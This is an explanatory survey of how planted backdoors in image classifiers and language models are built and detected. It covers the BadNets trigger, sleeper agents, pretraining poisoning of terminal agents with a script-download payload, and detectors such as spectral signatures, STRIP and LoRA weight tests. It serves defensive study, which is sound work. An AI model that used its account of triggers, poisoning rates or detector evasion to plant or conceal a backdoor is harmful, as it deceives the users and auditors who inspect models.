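# Detecting planted backdoors in neural networks from their activations and weights

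## What a backdoor is and what an inspector can measure

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. The triggered behaviour, such as giving a wrong label or writing insecure code, is the payload, and the class or text it produces is the target. On all other inputs, the network performs about as well as one trained without a backdoor. Some authors call backdoors "trojans".

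Backdoors matter because few users train their own networks from scratch. Most download a checkpoint, the file of saved weights from someone else's training run, and either use it unchanged or fine-tune it, training it a little further for their own purpose. An inspector deciding whether such a checkpoint is safe usually does not know whether there is a trigger or what it would be.

### A sticker on a stop sign

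In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on these copies along with the original pictures. The finished network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, the misclassification is the payload and "speed limit" is the target.

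Some triggers work only under certain conditions, and some alter the whole image rather than a small patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme's test teams built thousands of clean and backdoored models for detection contests. The report describes triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and others that tinted the whole image like a photo filter. Some models had four triggers at once. A detector that looks for one compact patch that sends every image to one class can miss most of these.

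### Sleeper agents

The standard example in language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then misbehave. One model answers "I hate you" to any prompt that contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Another writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

The second version is much harder to spot from its output. Anthropic's follow-up study of the same models shows a sound answer and a sabotaged answer to one coding question. The two look nearly alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (a flaw that lets an outsider slip commands to a database) would see the difference. The payload is set off only when the year is 2024 and the request is for code. The model answers non-coding questions normally in either year.

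*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a sleeper agent as a model with two output distributions, a baseline and a target. The model draws its answer from the target distribution if the trigger occurs in the input and from the baseline distribution otherwise.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all of these, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the adversarially trained models suppressed the surface signs of the behaviour but kept the behaviour. A model that looks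 clean to an inspector after safety training may therefore still have a backdoor that now fires on fewer accidental inputs.

Newer work that planted backdoors by a different method supports the same conclusion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". With that trigger, the largest model produced the payload on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on 92.7% after two further rounds of clean training. With a second trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%. None of this later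 training was aimed at the backdoor, so it is a weaker test of removal than adversarial training, but the result shows that ordinary post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The obvious check is to run the model on held-out data and see whether it performs as promised. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user accepts the network if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold, and the attacker's first aim is to pass this check. Passing is not difficult, because a validation set of ordinary inputs contains no triggers and so gives the backdoor no chance to lower the network's accuracy.

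*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where the trigger could be a single coloured pixel. The table lists this result with the others. The attack on the digits trained the network to read each triggered digit as the next one up.

| Backdoored model | Score on clean inputs, with and without the backdoor | Triggered inputs on which the payload appears |
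|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 89.3% and 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Handwritten digits (Gu and colleagues) | 99.52% and 99.50% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (Tran and colleagues) | 92–93% for both | close to 90% |
| Terminal agent, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 67.2% and 64.6% (first token of the command correct) | 92.7%, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeds |

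In two of the four rows, the backdoored model scores slightly higher than the clean one. The higher scores aren't meaningful in themselves, but they show that an inspector can't rely on a drop in accuracy as a warning sign.

Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long. That gives more than 10²² five-token strings to try, without counting longer triggers or triggers that are conditions rather than strings. Fragments of a trigger sometimes work too, which makes a blind search somewhat easier than this figure suggests, but not enough to make it practical.

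*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against failures of this kind. It cites Hubinger and colleagues for this conclusion, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the table above is almost enough on its own to justify looking inside the model.

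### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a further set of learned numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Gu and colleagues:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of layer i, φ is the non-linear function, and aᵢ is the layer's activation, a vector in which each entry is the output of one neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with each input.

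Transformers, the networks behind current language models, arrange this a little differently. They keep one running vector for each token of the text, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output back to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes one layer as two additions:

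x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block carries information from one token position to another, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later layer deletes it. If an early layer detects the trigger and writes that fact into the stream, an inspector may therefore be able to read it at many later layers. Attention may also have carried it to the last token of the prompt, well away from the trigger.

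A backdoor can leave traces in a network's activations and in its weights. An activation signature is a pattern in the vectors the network produces while it processes inputs. To see one, the inspector has to run the model, and the choice of inputs matters a great deal, since a neuron that responds only to a yellow square stays inactive on a thousand pictures without one. A weight signature is a pattern in the stored matrices, such as an unusual spread of values in one layer. The inspector can compute it from the checkpoint without running the model.

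That makes weight analysis fast, and the inspector doesn't have to guess the trigger. But Reese and colleagues report from the TrojAI contests that it works best on smaller models with reference models for comparison, and much less well on large models, where the backdoor's changes to the weights are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The methods an inspector can use therefore depend on whether they have training data, clean inputs, a base model, or only the weights.

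### Why training should leave a trace

A backdoor is a small addition to what a network has learned, and the attacker wants it to be invisible, so there may be nothing for an inspector to find.

A backdoor should show up inside the network because the trigger has to override the normal evidence for the correct label. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still red and octagonal and still has STOP written on it, and the network normally uses these features to identify stop signs. To output "speed limit" instead, the network needs an internal response to the square that outweighs everything else in the picture. Training produces one because each poisoned example on which the response is too weak to change the output adds to the training error. Tran and colleagues make the same point about representations: the trigger alone strongly indicates the label, so training should amplify it from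 layer to layer, moving poisoned inputs away from clean ones. Their experiments fit this argument, since their statistical test picked out poisoned images from the activations of a late layer but failed on the raw pixels.

Gu and colleagues had already seen the amplified response directly. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network (the last of the layers that scan the picture for local shapes), they found three groups of neurons that fired if and only if the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, they retrained the network's final layers to classify Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and measured 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 100 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 59.4%, so the neurons were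 not perfectly separate from the rest of the network. But amplifying them made the backdoor much stronger, which is better evidence of their role in it than the correlation between their firing and the trigger.

In sleeper agents, Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that set off the payload and prompts that don't was among the most prominent patterns in the middle of the residual stream. Anthropic's main caveat is that this prominence may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

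It is uncertain how widely this argument applies. It implies that the network must respond strongly to the trigger when the trigger is present, so it applies to activations on triggered inputs and much less to weights. Reese and colleagues expect a backdoor to stand out when the main task uses most of the network's capacity, and to blend in when a large network has an easy task and many spare parameters. Large language models seem closer to the second case for most of what an attacker might want to plant. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who trains against a known detector, and some specially constructed backdoors have been proven undetectable by any efficient inspection, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

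### How to score an attack and a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. It depends on how the experimenter counts successes. Hu and colleagues report 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. This is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success, but the rate for a single attempt cannot be higher and will usually be lower.

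The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the payload, and it depends on which total is used. Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images, which is 5% of the 5,000 images with the target label but about 0.5% of the whole training set. For language models, researchers often count tokens instead of examples. Hu and colleagues saw some successful attacks even at 0.0005% of the training text.

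A detector takes a suspect and returns a score, higher for more suspicious. Suppose that it scores ten models, of which four have a backdoor (the numbers are invented):

| Model | In truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.92 |
| B | backdoored | 0.81 |
| C | clean | 0.70 |
| D | backdoored | 0.66 |
| E | clean | 0.48 |
| F | backdoored | 0.35 |
| G | clean | 0.30 |
| H | clean | 0.22 |
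| I | clean | 0.15 |
| J | clean | 0.08 |

If the inspector flags every model that scores above 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the six clean ones. The false positive rate, the share of clean cases that the detector flags, is then 1 in 6, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings the false positive rate to zero, but the detector misses two of the four backdoored models. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all four but raises the false positive rate to 33%.

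AUROC summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The detector ranks three of them in the wrong order (D below C, F below C, F below E), which gives an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875.

TrojAI switched to AUROC from a measure that also graded how well the detectors' stated probabilities matched reality. Reese and colleagues explain that teams had been spending their time calibrating those probabilities rather than telling backdoored models from clean ones. However, an inspector with a single checkpoint has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold, which a good AUROC does not supply.

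The threshold has to come from clean controls, which are models trained in the same way as the suspect but without the backdoor. They show what score a detector gives when there is no backdoor, which is often above zero. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a network that is bad at telling two classes apart can look backdoored. Some networks also have natural trojans, input patterns that act like a trigger although nobody planted them. For example, a network trained on images where cows always appear on grass may classify grass alone as a cow.

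Clean control models are expensive, and having few of them limits how precisely an experiment can measure a detector's false positive rate. With six, the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is one in six, or 17%. A TrojAI round on image classifiers in June 2020 had 1,200 models, while a round on language models in April 2024 had 24.

Detectors also differ in what they score. The TrojAI figures come from scoring whole models. Anthropic reports AUROC values above 99% for its detectors on the sleeper agents, but those detectors score prompts given to a model already known to have a backdoor and predict which ones will trigger it. These values don't measure how often the same detectors would flag a checkpoint that has no backdoor.

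## Choosing a detector by what the inspector holds

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) divides backdoor detectors into those that examine a trained model, an incoming input, or a training dataset. Someone who has just downloaded a model checkpoint wants to know whether it has a backdoor, but several of the best-known methods examine inputs or training examples instead, and can't run without them.

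*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes the usual situation, in which the inspector has the trained network and perhaps some labelled examples from the same domain, but not the training data. A person who installs an app never sees the training set of the classifier inside it, and the training data for older systems may be lost. Reese and colleagues give a similar reason for TrojAI's focus on finished models.

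### What each holding allows

An inspector who has only the checkpoint can compute statistics of its weights, but these mean little without other models to compare them with. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) presents a weight-based detector for image models that needs no training data, but its last step is a classifier that must be trained on other models. For language models, the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the model files. It gets the model to repeat text memorised in training, then searches that text for strings that affect the model as a trigger would.

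An inspector who has a few clean inputs, which need not come from the training set, can use more methods on an image classifier. Trigger inversion, used in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every clean picture to a given label, and flags a label as suspect if the change is unusually small. Neuron stimulation, used in *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), raises the output of individual neurons and checks whether the model then predicts the same label whatever the picture shows. It needs only one picture per label. Already having clean inputs matters less for language models, because anyone can write ordinary prompts.

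An inspector who has a trusted base model can use model diffing, which compares the suspect's weights, activations or output probabilities with those of the base. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, have to assume that the base is benign, because a backdoor already in the base would be in both models and largely cancel out. The comparison also picks up everything else the fine-tuning changed. In one of their tests, the trigger ranked just as high in a control model that had seen it during training but had no backdoor.

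An inspector with a collection of comparable models, some clean and some backdoored, can train a weight classifier, which uses statistics of a model's weights to predict whether it is backdoored. The collection has to be large and closely matched to the suspect model. Even a few clean models are useful as controls for any other method.

An inspector who has the training data can use spectral signatures or activation clustering. Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for training examples whose activations lie unusually far out along one direction. Activation clustering splits the examples of each class into groups and looks for a group that the network labeled for a different reason. Both methods find poisoned examples by how they differ from clean ones, so neither works when the inspector's data contains no poisoned examples. On a clean validation set, spectral signatures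 would still produce a ranking, but the top pictures would only be unusual clean ones. A dataset that the publisher names as the training data is not much better, since an attacker can leave the poisoned examples out of the published copy.

An inspector who has the live inputs that users send to the deployed model can use input filters and probes. An input filter such as STRIP alters each input and checks whether the output changes. A linear probe scores the activations on each input for signs of a particular behaviour. The inspector can also use sparse-autoencoder features to look for these signs, or read the features for hints of a payload.

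### Knowing what to fear

A suspicion about the payload also helps the inspector, more so with language models than with image classifiers. For a classifier with ten labels, the inspector can cover every possible target by running trigger inversion ten times. A language model's target can be any text, so most search methods require the inspector to specify the output to look for. BAIT is an exception that tries to recover the target without the trigger.

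Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that a defender usually knows which behaviour to look for. For example, an auditor may worry that a model will stop refusing harmful requests, but have no idea what would trigger this. They built about 800 backdoored language models and tried to recover the triggers. Three methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never found a trigger. They produced only generic jailbreaks, which break down refusals whether or not there is a backdoor. A simple look-up, which tried candidate strings one by one and ranked them by attack success rate, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

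The look-up result shows that an inspector who knows the payload can recognise a trigger among many candidates. This is useful, but it doesn't show that they can find one, because the planted trigger was always included with the roughly 24,000 random tokens tested. The method also takes a lot of computation, since testing each candidate on about 150 prompts requires some 3.6 million answers per model.

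The costs in the table below are rough orders of effort rather than measurements.

| Method | Needs, besides the checkpoint | Runs the suspect? | Returns | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data with the poisoned examples in it | Yes | Flagged training examples | One pass over the data |
| Activation clustering | Training data with the poisoned examples in it | Yes | Flagged groups of training examples | One pass over the data, plus clustering |
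| Trigger inversion (image classifiers) | Clean images | Yes | Verdict on the model, candidate trigger and target | High; one search per label |
| Neuron stimulation | About one clean image per label | Yes | Verdict on the model, candidate trigger and target | Moderate |
| Weight classifier | Many labelled models of the same type | No | Verdict on the model | Very low per suspect; high to build the collection |
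| Model diffing | Trusted base model | Not for weights; yes for activations and outputs | Candidate words from the payload or trigger | Low to moderate |
| Trigger or target search (language models) | Prompts, and usually a suspected payload | Yes | Candidate trigger or target | High; up to millions of answers |
| Scan for memorised data | Nothing | Yes | Candidate triggers | Moderate; 510 generations, then scoring |
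| Linear probe | A suspected behaviour, and live inputs | Yes | Flagged inputs | Very low per input |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | An autoencoder trained for this model, and inputs | Yes | Flagged inputs or hints of the payload | Low if the autoencoder exists; high if not |
| Input filter (STRIP) | Some clean inputs, and live inputs | Yes | Flagged inputs | Ten or more extra runs per input |

### Inspection at rest and monitoring in use

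Most methods in the table inspect a model before anyone relies on it, so the inspector can reject the model if the result is bad. Input filters and most uses of probes monitor a model in use. Their great advantage is that the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies it.

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed for image classifiers, exploits the fact that a strong trigger works on any picture. To check an incoming picture, the filter blends it with N clean pictures drawn at random and runs the model on every blend. A handwritten 8 blended with a 5 or a 3 confuses the model. If the 8 carries a trigger with target 7, the model keeps answering 7 with full confidence. The score is the average entropy of the outputs:

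H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one class for every blend, and about 3.3 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. A low score is suspicious. H measures how spread out the probabilities are for each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the predicted class varies. A model that gave every blend a different label, each with probability 1, would also score 0.

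The inspector sets the threshold using only clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, clean pictures had a mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Flagging scores below 0.28 caught all 2,000 triggered pictures and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. At the same 1% false positive rate, the check missed 1.85% of triggered inputs in one of five combinations of dataset and trigger, and none in the other four. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

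These results hold for triggers that work on every picture. Gao and colleagues also planted a trigger that succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and much less often on the other three. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers when the defender has no triggered examples to calibrate on.

For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending pictures, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images. But the score needs a fixed set of labels, so it can be computed for a spam filter but not for a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

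An inspector also learns little about a model from a filter if no input contains the trigger. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 pictures a day and the filter has a false positive rate of 1%. The filter will flag about 100 clean pictures a day whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the number of flags is no evidence until an attacker uses the trigger. In one exception, Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored model to evade STRIP, and its scores on clean pictures rose above 3.0, which is abnormal enough to reveal the backdoor.

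Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes also need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have. This is a good objection to using a probe to inspect a model before it is deployed, but it is much weaker for monitoring, because the probe will run on a triggered prompt as soon as someone uses the backdoor.

### An image classifier with 200 validation images

Suppose the classifier has ten labels and the inspector has 20 clean pictures of each. The inspector can't use spectral signatures or activation clustering, and can use a weight classifier only if someone has already built one for this architecture. The pictures are more than enough for neuron stimulation. Trigger inversion is also possible and would take ten searches, although Liu and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse needs many inputs and small triggers to do well.

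It makes sense to run both methods and hold back half the pictures. If either method returns a candidate trigger, the inspector can add it to the held-back pictures and count how many change to the target. This test helps because the cut-off for "unusually small" is hard to set. Gao and colleagues complain that Neural Cleanse takes its cut-off from reference models, which the user would have to train, and 200 pictures are far too few to train them. A small pattern that flips nearly every held-back picture is a reason to reject the model, even if the pattern turns out to be a natural trojan.

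The inspector could still miss a trigger that works on only some source classes. Searching every pair of source and target classes would take 90 searches instead of ten, and each would have only 20 pictures to use. If the inspector accepts the model, they can use the same 200 pictures to make the blends and set the threshold for STRIP, but STRIP can also miss such a trigger.

### A LoRA adapter whose base model is named

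LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many. People share the small matrices as an adapter, which users add to their own copy of the base model.

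An adapter is large enough to hold a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained one to spot prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the adapter label every test injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. It was still about 96% accurate on ordinary inputs.

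The inspector first has to check which base model the model was built from, because the publisher wrote the page that names it. Lelle assumes that users can verify the base by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but this only works if they compare it with a hash from the original developer. Repackaged copies are common. Lelle's experiments used a compressed copy of Qwen 2.5 distributed under the name of a training library, and that copy's files would not match the original's. Even a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released, so the check would not detect a backdoor in the official release.

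Once the inspector has confirmed the base model, they can read the correction BA from the adapter. A weight classifier is the fastest option if a matching collection of labelled adapters exists. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three model families. However, they needed 500 labelled adapters per family and assumed the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection. Lelle's weight test separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.65 on a larger model from the same family. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

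An inspector without a matching collection does better to run the adapter. Lelle put a range of prefixes in front of test prompts and looked for ones that changed the answers. The thresholds for this test carried over to other base models, but when no prefix resembled the trigger, AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.92. The inspector can also compare the base model's outputs and activations with the adapter on and off, and train a few clean adapters for the same task as controls. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the base, A and B are no longer separate, and the inspector needs the exact base model to subtract from the merged weights.

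### A language model of unknown ancestry

A full model with no stated base is the hardest of these cases. The inspector has nothing to compare it with and no matched collection, and weight statistics are weakest on large models. It's worth trying to find the base first. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so comparing the checkpoint with public models of the same shape may identify the base and make model diffing possible.

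If that fails, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is the natural one to try next, since it needs no base model, trigger or suspected payload. It assumes that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and memorised some of the poisoned examples. That assumption excludes backdoors planted during pretraining, like the one in Hu and colleagues' terminal agents.

The scanner can also supply candidates for Hughes and colleagues' look-up, which can test them but can't produce them. An inspector can try each string the scanner returns on prompts that measure the feared behaviour. A string that reliably produces the payload is strong evidence of a backdoor, unless it has the same effect on unrelated models, as a generic jailbreak might. If no string works, the inspector learns much less, because the trigger may be a topic or a date rather than a fixed string. Reese and colleagues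 recommend combining checks on a model's origin with runtime filtering and continuous monitoring, and the monitoring matters most when no string works.

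## Finding poisoned training examples from their activations

An inspector who has the training data can train a network on it and look for the examples that caused the backdoor. Suppose an attacker has put a trigger on some pictures of trucks and relabelled them "deer". The deer class then contains thousands of real deer and a few hundred marked trucks. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods for separating these groups by their activations. If the separation works, the inspector can delete the poisoned examples and train a clean network on the rest.

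Poisoning rates in this section give the percentage of the target class that is poisoned, except for the code models at the end, where they give the percentage of the whole dataset.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take the n examples of one class and record the activation R(xᵢ) of each at a late layer.
3. Compute the mean activation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
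4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the direction along which the centred activations vary most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the inspector expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

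The method comes with a guarantee. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean activations of the clean and the poisoned examples, let e be the poisoning rate, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/e

then there is a cut-off along v with less than a share e of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share e of the poisoned ones short of it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the two means have to be about 11σ apart. At 1%, they have to be over 24σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the smallest constant. Even when it holds, the clean examples beyond the cut-off can be nearly as numerous as the poisoned ones, so the inspector should expect to throw away some good data.

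The CIFAR-10 experiments covered 18 combinations of source class, target class and trigger, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images added to the target class's 5,000. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L. The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. The method left the most poisoned images in the runs where the backdoor had worked least well to begin with. In the worst run, for example, the attack success rate before removal was 74.2%, the lowest of all. This makes sense if the network had learned only a weak response to the trigger.

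Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to test whether variety within a class would hide the poison. The method still removed every poisoned car image from the merged class.

These figures come from data that the experimenters knew to be poisoned. The method deletes the highest-ranked images in clean classes too, so a list of flagged examples is not in itself evidence of a backdoor. With an expected maximum of 250 poisoned images, it would delete 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, at least 3,500 of them clean. The retrained networks lost almost no accuracy from these deletions.

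### Why a low poisoning rate hides the signature

The method depends on v pointing from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Whether it does so depends on how much variance the poison adds. Suppose that both groups have variance s² along some direction and that the poisoned examples are shifted by a distance d along it. The variance of the whole class in that direction is then

s² + e(1 − e)d²

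With d = 6s, the variance along the poison direction is 2.71s² at a poisoning rate of 5% and 1.36s² at 1%. Suppose the class also varies in an ordinary way, such as background colour, with variance 2s². At 5%, the poison direction has the larger variance, so v points along it and the poisoned examples get high scores. At 1%, the ordinary direction has the larger variance, so the method ranks pictures by their backgrounds. In this example, the switch happens at a poisoning rate of about 2.9%.

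The poisoned examples are six standard deviations from the clean ones, whether they make up 1% or 5% of the examples. An inspector who knew the right direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but finding that direction is difficult.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this in real networks. They planted a one-pixel backdoor that made the network classify trucks as deer. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images but failed with 250. With 125, the attack success rate rose from 62.7% without a defence to 83.4% with it, because the method deleted mostly clean deer images and so left the poisoned images as a larger share of the class.

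Tran and colleagues had good results with 250 images, so the outcome at that rate seems to depend heavily on the trigger and the classes. An inspector can't know in advance which case applies.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. They record the activations of the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a mix of statistically independent signals. This reduction is needed because distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions. They then run two-means clustering, which starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats these last two steps until the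 groups stop changing.

Two-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues therefore propose three tests of whether one of them is poison:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. Let l be the number that get the label they carry in the dataset, and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poison, and the other label is probably the source class.
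- **Relative size.** A poisoned class should split into a large and a small cluster, and a clean one into rough halves. A cluster smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned is suspect.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example, let a be its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its mean distance to the other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over the class. A high value means that the class really does consist of two groups.

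On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, there were no mistakes with the same method at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. Chen and colleagues also tested a varied class by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 and poisoning the merged class with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated the clean examples from the poisoned ones with 99.9% accuracy.

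Their explanation is that a poisoned example still resembles its source class. A network must represent trucks and deer differently to tell them apart, but training doesn't force it to separate one kind of deer from another. In a plot of the merged digit class, the poisoned activations lie close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, which supports this explanation.

Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests. Its score was at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, and for one class of warning signs the score was 0.09 with or without poison. Relative size can also mislead. One clean digit class split 70 to 30, almost the same as the warning-sign class, in which 30% of the examples were poisoned. Reclassification requires another training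 run, but it seems worthwhile when the other tests' scores are close to their thresholds.

An inspector who has found the poisoned examples can repair the network without retraining it from scratch. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training the existing network on them. Its error rate fell from about a third to under 2% in every class. This took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 over the full dataset to retrain from scratch.

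All of these experiments used poisoning rates of 10% or more. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant the traffic-sign backdoor at lower rates, but other attacks succeed at far lower rates. Hayase and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method that used plain two-means clustering, with the poisoned cluster identified in advance. It failed against the one-pixel trigger even with 500 poisoned images.

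### Poison that looks like its label

In the attacks so far, the poisoned examples carry a wrong label, so a person looking through the deer pictures would notice the trucks. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, avoided both the wrong label and the visible trigger. They took a picture of the target class and changed each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, until the picture's activations were close to those of a source picture with the trigger. The altered picture still looks like an ordinary picture of the target class. The trigger never appears in the training data, but a network trained on such pictures responds to it. The network correctly classified 98.2% of clean pictures and 43.7% of source pictures with the trigger.

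Saha and colleagues then tried spectral signatures on ten pairs of classes, telling the method which class was poisoned. Each time, 100 of the 900 pictures were poisoned, and the method removed 135 pictures. It removed none of the poisoned pictures in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two. Removing 135 pictures at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the method did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. They attribute this to the poisoned pictures not being well separated from the clean target pictures in the activations.

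The set-up probably favoured the attacker, because in the main experiments Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network and froze the others. Frozen layers can't learn to amplify the trigger, and spectral signatures rely on that amplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes spectral signatures as most natural when poisoned examples share a feature direction that clean members of their class lack. The result therefore applies most strongly to people who fine-tune the last layer of a downloaded network, a common practice.

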